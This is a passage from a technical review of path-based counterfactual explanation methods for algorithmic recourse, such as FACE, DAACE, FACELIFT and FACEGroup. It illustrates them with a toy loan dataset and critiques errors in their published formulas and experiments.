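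The third substitute is the ε-graph, which links all records within ε of each other and replaces k/(N η_d) with ε^d. Its rationale is weaker than that of the k-nearest-neighbour graph. A record's k nearest neighbours are closer in a dense region, so the length of its edges reflects the local density. In an ε-graph the maximum edge length is the same everywhere, and records in dense regions have more edges instead. Alamgir and von Luxburg note that shortest paths in an unweighted ε-graph approach the straight-line distance, whatever the density.

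### Running the search

With a way to price edges, FACE works in four steps:

1. It links all pairs of records that are close enough and computes the cost of each link.
2. It deletes links that represent forbidden changes. A bank could prepare one graph for everybody, with no links between people of different sex, and then delete more for a particular applicant, such as any that would require her to divorce.
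3. It lists the possible targets. These are the training examples for which the model's confidence in the desired class is at least t_p and the estimated density is at least t_d.
4. It runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a graph, from the applicant to the targets.

Deleting links from the graph is quick, but an applicant who weights the changes differently needs a new graph. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of someone who considers changing jobs twice as hard as changing marital status.

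On the loan data, with ε = 1.5 and edges weighted by length alone (g = 1), the search finds the chain described earlier, from x = (3, 1) through r1 = (3, 2) and r2 = (4, 3) to D = (5, 4), with a total length of 3.83. It finds no path to C = (6, 1).

Raising ε to 3 adds several edges, including a direct one from x to C, so C becomes the target with the shortest path by length alone. Weighting the edges by density can reverse that order. Suppose the estimated density is 0.01 at the midpoint of every edge that leads to C and 0.2 at the other midpoints, and let g be the negative natural logarithm. The weight per unit of length is then −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.61 on the edges that lead to C and −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61 on the others.

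Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a running list of the cheapest known cost of reaching each record. It repeatedly settles the cheapest record on the list and checks whether going through it makes any other record cheaper:

| Record settled | Its cost | Changes to the list |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | r1 at 1.61, r2 at 3.60, C at 13.82 |
| r1 | 1.61 | D at 6.16, through r1 |
| r2 | 3.60 | D falls to 5.87, through r2 |
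| D | 5.87 | none, since D is a target and the search ends |

The route through r2 to D has a total weight of 5.87, compared with 13.8 for the single step to C. FACE therefore returns D, although C is closer to the applicant.

Neither threshold in the third step checks whether the model's prediction for the target was correct. Customer G = (3.5, 1) defaulted, but the model accepts her because she falls in its accidental pocket. If her record were in the data, she would be one step of 0.5 from the applicant, and FACE would probably return her. The density threshold would be unlikely to exclude her without also excluding D, since G has a neighbour 1.12 away and D's nearest is 1.41 away. NICE's correctness filter would remove her, and a developer could easily add the same filter to FACE.

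The search takes fairly little computation. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2025) gives an upper bound of order N³ on its running time for N records, assuming it repeats Dijkstra's algorithm for each target. The repetition is unnecessary, because one run from the applicant finds the shortest path to every record. Storing the graph is harder because the number of pairs grows with the square of N. Valero-Leal and colleagues estimate that a graph of 100,000 records would take close to 80 gigabytes.

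### Errors in the published algorithm

The printed FACE algorithm has an error in its second line. It drops an edge if the two records are more than ε apart *and* the change between them is allowed. The surrounding text makes clear that it should drop an edge if the records are more than ε apart *or* the change is forbidden. A developer who implements the printed version will keep every forbidden edge, whatever its length.

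Suppose the applicant knows that her income will not rise unless she stays longer in her job. The direct change from x to C is then forbidden, and its length of 3 is also twice the limit of ε = 1.5. The condition as printed keeps it anyway. If routes are compared by length alone, FACE would recommend this change because the permitted route to D is longer, at 3.83.

The algorithm also treats edges as two-way, although some changes go only one way. Poyiadzi and colleagues give age as an example. Enforcing one-way changes requires a directed graph, with separate edges for each direction. The weight of 0 that they give a missing edge also can't be used as a distance, because a shortest-path search would treat the missing edge as an edge of length zero.

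The printed k-nearest-neighbour density formula omits the exponent d from the distance in its denominator, so it is correct only for a single feature. With two features, 1,000 records and k = 50, an edge of length 0.1 should give a density of about 1.6, but the printed formula gives 0.16. The ε-graph formula has the same omission. Poyiadzi and colleagues credit both formulas to Sajama and Orlitsky, but according to Alamgir and von Luxburg, Sajama and Orlitsky used an explicit density estimate on ε-graphs. The version without an explicit estimate matches Alamgir and von Luxburg's own result for k-nearest-neighbour graphs.

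In any case, that result does not cover FACE's experiments, because it requires a g that rises with density and FACE uses −log, which falls. With −log, an edge's weight grows more than proportionally with its length. For such weights, Alamgir and von Luxburg expected the search to choose many short edges over a few long ones, but they did not manage to prove this.

The logarithm causes a more serious problem. The algorithm is defined for densities between 0 and 1, but a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Suppose the bank measured income in units of $100,000 and time in the job in decades. All distances would shrink to a tenth, and the same records would be packed a hundred times as densely. The density of 0.2 would become 20, and −ln(20) is about −3, so the step from r2 to D would have a negative weight. Dijkstra's algorithm does not allow negative weights. If the graph's edges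 worked in both directions, no route would have the lowest total weight, because going back and forth between r2 and D would lower the total every time.

This is likely in practice, because developers often scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. The data then lie in a box of volume 1, so their density averages 1 over the box and must exceed 1 somewhere unless the data are uniform.

The consequences are worse for the ε-graph. With two features and ε = 1, the printed formula estimates the density on an edge of length t as 1/t. No edge is longer than 1, so the estimate is never below 1 and no edge has a positive weight. Poyiadzi and colleagues report a run with these settings, so their code presumably differed from the formula.

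Smaller units create a different problem. If the bank measured income in units of $10 and time in thousandths of a year, and ε grew to match, the densities would be a million times lower. The logarithm would then add the same large amount to the weight of every unit of length, so the contrast between dense and sparse regions would hardly matter. The step to C would have a weighted length of about 55,260 and the route to D about 56,310, so FACE would return C instead of D.

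Dividing all densities by the highest one solves both problems, although travel through the densest spot then has zero weight. Another remedy is g(p) = 1/p, which is always positive. In the original units, C then has a total weight of 300 and D about 18, and changing all the units by the same factor multiplies every weight equally.

Bijral and colleagues offer a simpler alternative that needs no density estimate or step limit. They raise the length of each edge to a power above 1, which penalises long jumps. With squared lengths, the direct step to C totals 9, and the route through r1 and r2 to D totals 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Short steps are possible only where records are close together, so this method indirectly favours paths through dense regions.

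*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024), which builds on FACE, has an error in the opposite direction. Its printed formula sets an edge's weight to its density times its length, which penalizes paths through dense regions. On the loan data, this formula would give 0.03 for C and 0.73 for D.

### The original experiments

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on a small artificial dataset with two features and on images of handwritten digits. For the artificial data they trained a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each. They required a confidence of at least 0.75 for the target and, with the kernel estimate, a density of at least 0.001. For each way of estimating density they then loosened the settings twice and plotted the five cheapest paths:

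| Density estimate | No counterfactual | "Good" counterfactual | "Bad" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.50 | ε = 2 |
| ε-graph | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.50 | ε = 1 |
| k nearest neighbours | k = 2, ε = 0.25 | k = 4, ε = 0.35 | k = 10, ε = 0.80 |

The labels "good" and "bad" are the FACE paper's own judgements of the plots. The paper describes it as realistic to start with strict settings and relax them until a counterfactual appears. But someone who relaxed ε from 0.25 straight to 2 would have found a bad counterfactual first. The difference is easy to see on a plot, but data with twenty features can't be plotted this way, and FACE has no score that distinguishes good counterfactuals from bad ones.

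They also ran the method of Wachter and colleagues on the same data and concluded from the plots that its counterfactuals clearly lacked the properties they wanted.

The second test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. From each of two images of a zero, FACE searched for a path to an eight in a nearest-neighbour graph with k = 50. Both paths ran through other zeros whose shapes changed gradually, and ended at an eight. This shows that FACE can find a visually smooth sequence in data with hundreds of features. Bijral and colleagues had earlier published a similar path of length 15 through MNIST images of fives and twos.

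The experiments do not compare FACE quantitatively with any other method, and none of the data describe people, although the paper's motivating examples are insurance and mortgage applicants. Poyiadzi and colleagues left for future work both evaluating FACE on real data that change over time and checking how well its counterfactuals match the changes that really happen. The second would test their central idea more directly.

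In a later comparison on 15 synthetic datasets, Valero-Leal and colleagues found that the ε-graph version had higher path costs than the version that estimates density explicitly. In almost all settings it did worse than even Wachter's method, which ignores paths. However, they had removed the step limit from every version, and the ε-graph version relies on that limit more than the others do.

### How the settings change the answer

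The loan data show how much depends on ε. The table gives the cheapest route from x at five step limits, first by length alone and then with the density weights used above. (For the direct edge from x to D, it again assumes a density of 0.2.)

| Step limit ε | By length alone | With density weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | r1, r2, D (3.83) | r1, r2, D (6.16) |
| 2.5 | r2, D (3.65) | r2, D (5.87) |
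| 3 | C (3) | r2, D (5.87) |
| 4 | C (3) | D (5.80) |

The density weights keep D as the target, but they do not keep the intermediate points on the path. Where density is constant, a straight line never has a higher total weight than a detour, so FACE takes the longest step that ε allows. At ε = 4, the applicant is told only that she needs $20,000 more income and three more years in her job, with no intermediate stages. In *Simple Steps to Success*, Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023) compared FACE with their own method and found that a low threshold left few or no paths, while a high one gave trivial paths with a single edge. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) points out that a very small ε can also make the number of steps excessive.

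No single value of ε suits every dataset. Fragkathoulas and colleagues choose the smallest value that keeps nearly all records connected. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, this was 0.4 for the Adult census data but 3 for a dataset on school students. By Euclidean distance, a step of length 3 can move nine features from one end of their range to the other, so the student graph may be well connected, but its edges can represent large changes.

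Adding features tends to increase the distances between records, and the way a program codes categories can increase them too. If each occupation has its own column of zeros and ones, a change of occupation alters two columns and has length √2, or about 1.41. No single step can then change a person's occupation at ε = 0.4, while a single step at ε = 3 can change four features coded this way.

The units also matter, as they do for retrieval. If the bank recorded income in thousands of dollars and left ε at 1.5, the distance from r1 to r2 would rise from 1.41 to about 10, and the applicant could get no farther than r1.

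The choice of k has a similar effect in a nearest-neighbour graph. *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts* (2026) gives an example with 7,532 texts. Linking each text to its nearest neighbour (k = 1) left 1,505 separate pieces. With k = 2 there were 49, with k = 3 there were 6, and with k = 5 the graph was in one piece. At k = 2 the largest piece already held 97.5% of the texts, but no path connected the other 190 to it. In a lending dataset, the people outside the main piece would be those with unusual profiles, who may have the most trouble finding a route to approval on their own.

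Alamgir and von Luxburg state as a general rule that the graph is disconnected if k is below log N, which is about 8.9 for 7,532 records. The texts needed fewer neighbours than that, so the rule is only a rough guide for a particular dataset. Developers sometimes choose a fixed value instead. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used k = 50 and ε = 1 on both of its datasets. It also applied the changes from FACE's path in random order, which removes the feature that distinguishes FACE from retrieval.

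FACE's result also depends on which records are in the data, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If r2 were missing from the loan data, the applicant could not get past r1 at ε = 1.5, and FACE would find no counterfactual. If the data instead contained one more refused applicant, with an income of $45,000 and one year in the job, that record would lie halfway between x and C. The applicant could then reach C in two steps of 1.5. This route has a total length of 3, so FACE would return C instead of D if it ranked paths by length alone.

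Larger datasets reduce the influence of any one record, but they make the graph too big to store. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest using a random sample of the records and accepting less accurate counterfactuals. Valero-Leal and colleagues ran FACE on samples of 1,000 records. Records in a sample are farther apart, so an ε that suits the full data may be too small for the sample. Cutting 100,000 records to 1,000 increases the typical distance between neighbours tenfold with two features and by about 60% with ten.

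### When there is no path

FACE can fail even with a large ε. There may be no record that meets both thresholds, or the forbidden changes may cut the applicant off from every record that does. Fragkathoulas and colleagues built a graph of the Adult data in which nobody could change race or sex or become younger. The women's records fell into three separate pieces and the men's into five. A person can reach only records in her own piece, and even there she has no path to an accepted record if the only one belongs to someone younger. Their fairness audit of the model included only people who had at least one feasible counterfactual, so its measures of burden leave out the people with no path.

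Bijral and colleagues used density-based distances to guess missing labels, assuming that points in the same dense region tend to belong to the same class and that sparse regions separate the classes. This assumption conflicts with FACE's need for a dense route from one class to another. If the assumption holds for a dataset, every route to a better decision must cross a gap, and the user must raise ε until a single step can span it. That step is the one that changes the decision, as with the jump from the last zero to the eight in the MNIST paths. FACE is better suited to data in which the classes overlap or shade into each other, as they probably do among loan applicants with middling incomes.

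A failed search shows only that, at the chosen settings, no chain of sampled records leads from the applicant to an acceptable target. She may still be able to improve her position in a way that is not represented in the data. The bank could raise ε until a path appears, which will eventually happen if no rule forbids the direct change to some target. But that path may be a single large step across the gap that FACE was meant to avoid. A bank that uses FACE should therefore report the longest step along with the path, so that the applicant can see whether she faces a series of small changes or one very large one.

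## Path methods that change or replace the data graph

FACE needs a graph of all the records, allows a path to stop only at records, and gives each person a single path. Several later methods drop one or more of these features, and as a result most of them base their paths less closely on real people.

| Methods | What they change | Stops along the way | Final counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocalFACE | Build only the part of the graph near one person's route | Records | May be invented, but lies near a record |
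| DAACE and BayesACE | Replace the graph with an estimate of the data's density | Invented | Invented |
| FACELIFT | Prefer routes that keep other options open | Records | A record |
| FGCE and FACEGroup | Serve many people with a few counterfactuals | Records | A record |
| Latent-space methods | Search among compressed versions of the data | Invented | Invented |

### Building only part of the graph

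*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* ran FACE on only a fraction of its data because the full graph takes so much memory. LocalFACE, the method in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, uses only records near the route. It needs the model's probability for the desired class, a density estimate, and a way to look up the k records nearest to any point.

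The first of LocalFACE's three stages finds a counterfactual. The program scores each of the k records nearest the current point by dividing the record's probability of the desired class by 1 plus its distance from that point. It then moves halfway towards the record with the highest score, with some momentum from earlier steps, and repeats both steps until the model's decision changes. Suppose the bank's model gives r1 = (3, 2) a 10% chance of acceptance and r2 = (4, 3) a 40% chance. With k = 2 and the applicant at x = (3, 1), r1 scores 0.1/2 = 0.05 and r2 scores 0.4/3.24, or about 0.12. The search therefore moves halfway to r2 and reaches (3.5, 2). No record has these values, but LocalFACE allows such a step if the whole line stays within ε of some record.

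The second stage builds a small graph. Starting again from the applicant, it adds nearby records one at a time, favouring those that lie towards the counterfactual and across dense data. It links two records if the data between them are dense enough, however far apart they are. The third stage runs Dijkstra's algorithm on this graph with one of two weight formulas. The first multiplies length by density, so it mistakenly penalises dense routes, as FACEGroup's printed formula does. The second uses length alone.

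The paper criticises FACE because a small ε cuts people in sparse regions off from the graph. Replacing the distance limit with a density limit may not help them much. The stricter of the two linking rules requires enough density at every point along a line, and every line from these people starts in a sparse region, so they may still have no links.

The paper tests LocalFACE on a random forest that predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge. LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 test patients, in 0.453 seconds on average. It used 50 of the 13,943 training records at each step, or about 0.36% (the paper gives 0.28%), and between 1.27% and 5.18% of them for each of the three example paths in the main text. But the constraints were loose, allowing age to change by about 25 years in either direction and length of stay by almost 12 days. One example path shortens the time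 a patient has already spent in intensive care, which is impossible, though the paper suggests that it may still prompt a clinician to reflect. The test did not compare LocalFACE with FACE or any other method.

LocalFACE's privacy benefit is also limited. The hospital still needs a searchable index of all its records, and every intermediate point on the path is a real patient's record. A clinician who sees the whole path sees several patients' data, whereas retrieval would show only one patient's.

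### Replacing the records with a density model

Valero-Leal and colleagues remove the records from the search altogether. Their method, DAACE (data-agnostic actionable counterfactual explanations), uses the training data once, to fit a model of their density p. It then looks for the cheapest path made of a few straight segments, with v intermediate points that can lie anywhere:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_v,\,x'}\ \sum_{i=0}^{v}\int_{x_i}^{x_{i+1}}-\log p(s)\,ds,\qquad x_0=x,\quad x_{v+1}=x'$$

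This is FACE's path cost, except that DAACE chooses the points freely and integrates along each segment instead of checking only its midpoint. The end point x′ must have high enough density and probability of the desired class. The printed density condition has the wrong sign and would require an unlikely end point. A penalty setting increases the cost of low-density regions.

With 20 features and one intermediate point, the search has to choose 40 numbers. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 candidate paths to counterfactuals sampled from the density model. It then mixes and alters them, keeping the best-scoring paths, for up to 1,000 generations.

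The standard version of DAACE estimates density with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between the data and a simple bell-shaped distribution. BayesACE instead uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which features depend on which, and models each feature as a linear function of those it depends on, plus random noise. An expert can inspect the diagram, but the linear form fits many datasets less well than the flow does. In both versions the density model also supplies the class probabilities, so the counterfactuals in the experiments explain the density model's own classifications. A bank that wanted to explain a separate lending model would have to substitute that model's predictions for the density model's.

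The density estimate is the only remaining tie to real people, and it can be wrong where the data have gaps. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) trained a normalizing flow on an artificial surface with a hole in the middle. The flow represented the hole poorly, and paths based on it ran straight through the hole. FACE can also cross a gap if its step limit is large, but its stops are always real records.

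### How DAACE compares with FACE

Valero-Leal and colleagues tested seven algorithms on 15 synthetic datasets with 4 to 54 features. They made each dataset by fitting a density to a real dataset and drawing new records from that density, so they knew the true density. The algorithms were DAACE, BayesACE, the method of Wachter and colleagues, two versions of FACE (one with a density estimate and one with an ε-graph), and versions of DAACE and FACE that used the true density. Each algorithm produced 15 counterfactuals for each of 24 combinations of settings on every dataset, or 5,400 per algorithm.

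DAACE found paths with significantly lower cost than FACE did, even when FACE had the true density and DAACE had only an estimate. This advantage more likely comes from DAACE's freedom to place points anywhere, since it can't come from knowing the density better. In the loan example with density weights, FACE's route through r2 to D = (5, 4) has a cost of 5.87. DAACE could follow the same route and stop just past the decision boundary, near (4.5, 3.5), at a cost of about 4.74, if the density there is above the threshold.

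FACE's small graphs probably added to the gap. Each graph contained 1,000 randomly chosen records, while the datasets had between 15,000 and 50,000. Valero-Leal and colleagues call this graph size reasonable given the number of features. Scaling down their memory estimate for larger graphs gives about 1.8 gigabytes for a graph of 15,000 records, so memory would not have prevented FACE from using every record in the eight smallest datasets.

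One intermediate point was usually enough. At the lowest penalty a straight line worked as well, while at higher penalties DAACE sometimes needed two points. A path with so few points is easy to explain to an applicant, but it gives her at most a couple of stages to aim for.

BayesACE had a lower median path cost than FACE with an estimated density (−0.07 compared with 0.08, on a standardised scale where lower is better), but the difference was not statistically significant. BayesACE did better at low penalties, while FACE did better at high ones, where the accuracy of the density estimate matters more.

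Valero-Leal and colleagues call the path cost "actionability", but it is the same quantity that DAACE minimises. A low cost means that a path is short or passes through dense data. It doesn't show that anyone could follow the path, so the name can mislead. In their study of environmental quality in 3,142 US counties, BayesACE proposed an overall improvement for Los Angeles that lowered the county's sociodemographic index by 1.9, while FACE proposed one that raised it by 0.6. Because BayesACE's path scored better, the researchers concluded that FACE's proposal might be unrealistic. The score can show that few existing counties resemble those on FACE's path, but not that Los Angeles could not take it.

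### Keeping other options open

FACE and DAACE look for the shortest path, but an applicant's plans may change partway along it. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, therefore compare paths by the alternatives they leave open. Their example is a loan applicant who could take a full-time job or go back to university. Each might lead to a loan, but starting one makes the other harder. They call all the paths and the relations between them the explanatory multiverse.

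Their first measure, the branching factor, shows how easily someone could switch to a different outcome. They illustrate it on the MNIST digits with two paths from an image of a 1 to an image of a 9. For each intermediate image, they take the shortest-path distance to every other digit class, average these distances, and take the negative logarithm. The branching factor is the average of these values along the path. The shorter path scored 0.38 and the longer one 0.41. If the logarithm is natural, this difference of 0.03 means the other digit classes were only about 3% closer along the longer path.

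Sokol and colleagues also let the user adjust the weight of early branching by multiplying the value for image i by γ^(i−1). They recommend a γ above 1 to reward early branching, but this gives more weight to branching later in the path.

Their second measure, opportunity potential, shows how much of the way to one counterfactual also brings the person closer to another. If z_a and z_b are the straight-line changes that lead to counterfactuals a and b, it is

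$$l_{a,b}=\frac{z_a\cdot z_b}{z_a\cdot z_a}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 cut to 1. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would give two identical counterfactuals a score of 0 instead of 1.) In the loan data, the change to C = (6, 1) is (3, 0) and the change to D is (2, 3). The opportunity potential of C with respect to D is 6/9, or 0.67, because raising her income as far as $50,000 also brings the applicant closer to D. In the other direction it is 6/13, or 0.46. C therefore keeps more options open.

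Their program, FACELIFT, measures the same thing along the edges of a graph. It links each record to its 20 nearest neighbours, finds the c closest counterfactuals, and returns the one with the highest average opportunity potential. Every stop is still a record. The table compares it with FACE for c = 5:

| Dataset | Distance, FACE | Distance, FACELIFT | Opportunity potential, FACE | Opportunity potential, FACELIFT |
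|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.16 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Adult | 3.59 | 3.71 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Credit Default | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The comparison with FACE is skewed in FACELIFT's favour, which appears to gain a lot of flexibility with only a 3% to 16% increase in distance. Sokol and colleagues measured FACE's opportunity potential against five alternatives that had to be at least one unit apart. FACELIFT's alternatives were the next counterfactuals on its own list, which could be close together.

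This matters because near-duplicates raise the score. Suppose the loan data also contained an accepted customer at (5, 4.1), almost identical to D. D's opportunity potential with respect to this customer is 1, so D's average rises from 0.46 to 0.73, while C's stays at 0.67. D now appears to leave more options open than C, although the new record gives the applicant no real new choice. A fairer test would apply the same spacing rule to both methods.

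### Covering a group with a few counterfactuals

A bank or regulator may want to know how hard it is for a whole group to get a better decision. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues study this in *FGCE* (2024), and later in *FACEGroup*, using a graph like FACE's that they call a feasibility graph. It has one-way edges, so that nobody can become younger, for example, and no edge can be longer than ε.

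Let X be the people who received the worse decision and S a small set of accepted records. Write A_x for all the records that person x can reach through the graph. Coverage is the number of people who can reach at least one member of S, and the cost of serving the group is set by the person who is worst off:

$$\text{coverage}(X,S)=\bigl|\{x\in X: S\cap A_x\neq\varnothing\}\bigr|,\qquad \text{cost}(X,S)=\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{x'\in S}\ \text{cost}(x,x')$$

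In the loan data with ε = 1.5, the three refused people x, r1 and r2 can all reach D, so D alone gives a coverage of 3. Their straight-line distances to D are 3.61, 2.83 and 1.41, so the cost is 3.61.

The two methods solve two versions of the problem, both with at most k counterfactuals. The first version sets a maximum cost and covers as many people as possible. For example, with a maximum of 3, D would cover only r1 and r2. The second sets the share of people to cover and minimises the cost.

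For the first version, FGCE repeatedly adds the counterfactual that covers the most people not yet covered. This rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. FACEGroup's rule, as printed, also counts people already covered, so it could choose several counterfactuals that cover the same people, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Comparing men and women

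Fragkathoulas and colleagues used FACEGroup to audit an income classifier trained on the Adult data, considering everyone the model put in the lower income class who had at least one feasible counterfactual. Covering all the women took at least 9 counterfactuals and a cost of at least 0.93, compared with 12 counterfactuals and a cost of 1.04 for all the men. The gap was wider in the earlier FGCE audit, which was limited to people whom a different model had wrongly put in the lower class. There, the women needed 5 counterfactuals and a cost of 0.7, and the men needed 12 and a cost of 1.2.

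These figures suggest that the models treat men less favourably, but group size could explain part of the difference. The Adult data contain about twice as many men as women. A larger group tends to need more counterfactuals and is more likely to include someone for whom a suitable one is very hard to find. The men's records also fall into more disconnected pieces than the women's, and each piece needs at least one counterfactual of its own.

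The costs of covering smaller shares of each group support this explanation:

| Share of the group covered | Cost, women | Cost, men |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 1.40 |

Men and women face nearly the same cost until the last quarter of each group, so the audit has found some men who are very hard to serve, not a general disadvantage for men. The last figure for men also conflicts with the earlier result, because the cost with 20 counterfactuals allowed should be no higher than the 1.04 reported for 12.

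FACEGroup also compares the disconnected pieces of the graph, most of which Fragkathoulas and colleagues label by race. They report that Black men and women face the greatest barriers. But they label the women's three pieces Black, American Indian, and Asian or Pacific Islander. None is labelled white, although most people in the Adult data are white. An auditor should check these labels before relying on the finding.

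They also compared FACEGroup with two other group methods. AReS produces a short list of if-then rules, and GLOBE-CE moves everyone in the same direction by different amounts. On Adult, with all constraints applied, AReS gave 16% of people a change that the feasibility graph allowed and GLOBE-CE gave 0.24%, while FACEGroup reached 100% with 21 counterfactuals. FACEGroup's score follows from its design, because it selects counterfactuals from that same graph and the audit leaves out anyone who cannot reach one. The other two scores are more informative because they show how often group advice breaks simple rules, such as not reducing a person's age.

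### Paths through a learned latent space

Other methods search among compressed versions of the data, using an autoencoder as NICE does to score plausibility. The autoencoder compresses each record into a latent code, and its decoder turns codes back into records. A program can start from the applicant's code, change it step by step until the model accepts the decoded result, and treat the decoded points as a path.

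The difficulty is that the decoder returns something for every code, including codes far from those of any training record. Pegios and colleagues address this with a decoder that gives both an average output μ and an uncertainty σ, which increases away from the training codes. From these they compute a matrix that measures the cost of moving in each direction from a code z:

$$M(z)=J_\mu(z)^{\top}J_\mu(z)+J_\sigma(z)^{\top}J_\sigma(z)$$

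J_μ and J_σ measure how fast μ and σ change as the code changes, so M gives a large weight to directions in which the uncertainty rises quickly. An ordinary search would move down the gradient of the prediction loss, the direction that improves the model's decision fastest. This method first multiplies the gradient by the inverse of M. For example, if the code has two numbers, the gradient is (1, 1), and M gives the two directions weights of 1 and 100, then the adjusted gradient is (1, 0.01), and the search moves almost entirely in the first direction.

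The search then rescales every step to the same length. If both directions have a penalty of 100, the adjusted direction is (0.01, 0.01), which after rescaling is the same step the ordinary search would take. The matrix can therefore steer the path around a gap when another direction has a lower penalty, but it doesn't keep the path within the data when every direction has the same penalty. Pegios and colleagues acknowledge that a path can leave the data, though at a high penalty.

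On Adult, the adjustment kept the results much closer to real records. After 100 steps, the average distance to the closest training record was 0.06, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary search. The adjusted search changed the prediction for slightly fewer people, 96% against 99%, and it was slower, reaching only 70% after 50 steps. When both searches also included constraints on fidelity, the gap in distance after 100 steps was much smaller, at 0.08 against 0.13.

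Even when the distance is small, the path is tied to the data less closely than a FACE path, because none of its points has to match a record. The start of the path is also inexact. If the autoencoder reconstructs the applicant x = (3, 1) as (3.2, 1.3), the path begins from someone who earns $2,000 more and has been in her job longer. Part of the difference between the applicant and her counterfactual would then come from the decoder's error rather than from a change the model requires.

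A further problem with images is that a decoded image can look realistic and still be an adversarial example. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that powerful image generators make this likely when the distance measure is vulnerable to adversarial changes. They measure distance using the internal features of a vision network trained to resist such changes. Changes too small for people to see should have little effect on these features.

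Zaher and colleagues' method also begins with a real example of the desired class. It draws a straight line in latent space from the input's code to that example's code and adjusts the points in between until the decoded images change as smoothly as possible. It then moves the end point closer to the input while keeping it in the desired class. At regular intervals, it scans the path for points that the model already puts in that class and makes the one closest to the input the new end point. They report that this outperformed earlier latent-space methods on three image datasets.

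The real example guides the search, but the final counterfactual need not resemble it or even be connected to it. In the loan data, the straight line from x to C passes through the accidental pocket at incomes between $34,000 and $36,000. If one of the path's points fell there, the scan would choose it because it would be the accepted point closest to the applicant. A distance measure based on a separate network may not prevent this, because the pocket is a fault in the model being explained. A developer could reduce the risk by moving the end point away from the real example only as long as the path stays in the desired class. The counterfactual would then be justified in the sense of Laugel and colleagues, provided the model classifies the real example correctly.

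## Whether a path through other people's records is one a person can follow

On the loan data, FACE leads the applicant from x = (3, 1) through r1 = (3, 2) and r2 = (4, 3) to D = (5, 4). To follow this path, she would stay in her job for a year without a raise, then gain $10,000 in income in each of the next two years. But r1, r2 and D are three different customers, and the data don't show that any of them ever moved from one of these positions to another. Anyone who offers the path as advice relies on a chain of reasoning:

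1. The records along the path lie close together.
2. So people make small changes of this kind.
3. So this applicant can make them, in this order.

FACE measures only the closeness in the first line. The other two are assumptions, and either can be false even if the line before it is true.

### From closeness to change

Most training sets are snapshots that record each person once. Suppose the bank's customers all work for one employer, which has lowered its starting salaries over the years and never gives raises. D joined four years ago on $50,000, r2 three years ago on $40,000, and r1 two years ago on $30,000. Their records form the same chain, but nobody's income has ever changed. The applicant could stay for three more years and still earn $30,000.

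A gap in the data is equally weak evidence that a change is impossible. A student who graduates and starts work may go from an income of $5,000 a year to $50,000 a year within a month, even though few records will have incomes in between.

Even when people make each of the changes along a path, no one person may make them all. For example, civil servants might account for the small raises at the start of a chain and sales staff for the large ones at the end. The applicant's circumstances also matter. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual plausible if it respects general limits on reality, and achievable if the particular person can reach it. Changing occupation is plausible, but education, location or family may rule it out for a given applicant. They add that dense data may mostly describe an ethnic majority, in which case density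 constraints would give minorities worse explanations.

Poyiadzi and colleagues never compared FACE's paths with real changes, so their experiments don't settle how often these assumptions hold.

### An accepted record one feature away

Suppose another bank's model uses three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has ever defaulted, whether she has a current account, and whether she has a guarantor. The model refuses everyone with a past default and accepts everyone else. An applicant at (1, 0, 0) has defaulted and has neither an account nor a guarantor. She can open an account and find a guarantor, but she can't undo the default. Her possible states are therefore (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the model refuses all of them.

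The training data also contain a customer at (0, 0, 0), whom the model accepts and who repaid. She differs from the applicant in one feature, so no counterfactual could be sparser. Her record passes the connection test and may lie in the densest part of the data, since most customers have never defaulted. Retrieval and NICE would both return it, and so would FACE unless someone had constrained it to treat defaults as permanent.

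Relying on density can also miss a feasible route. Suppose the model did accept (1, 1, 1), but no training record had those values. The applicant could get the loan by opening an account and finding a guarantor, but a method that stops only at records would not find that route.

### Checking every state a person can reach

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, start from what the person can do instead of from the records. They write A(x) for the set of changes open to a person x, including no change at all. Her reachable set is every state those changes lead to:

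$$R_A(x)=\{\,x+a : a\in A(x)\,\}$$

Their procedure, recourse verification, queries the model on every state in this set. She has recourse if the model accepts any of them, and provably has none if it rejects them all. A program that has listed only part of the set can still prove that recourse exists, but it has to abstain if it finds only rejections.

To build the set, a solver finds the smallest allowed change, and the program adds the resulting state to the list and forbids that change. These steps repeat until no allowed change is left. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program splits the features into groups that can change independently. With three groups of ten combinations each, it has to find 30 partial combinations instead of 1,000 complete ones. The finished sets don't depend on the model, so an auditor can reuse them for any number of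 models.

Real records can help here without relying on density. Suppose 5% of all customers who repaid have records inside an applicant's reachable set. A model that refused every state in that set would wrongly refuse at least those 5%. So any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of repaying customers must accept at least one state in that set.

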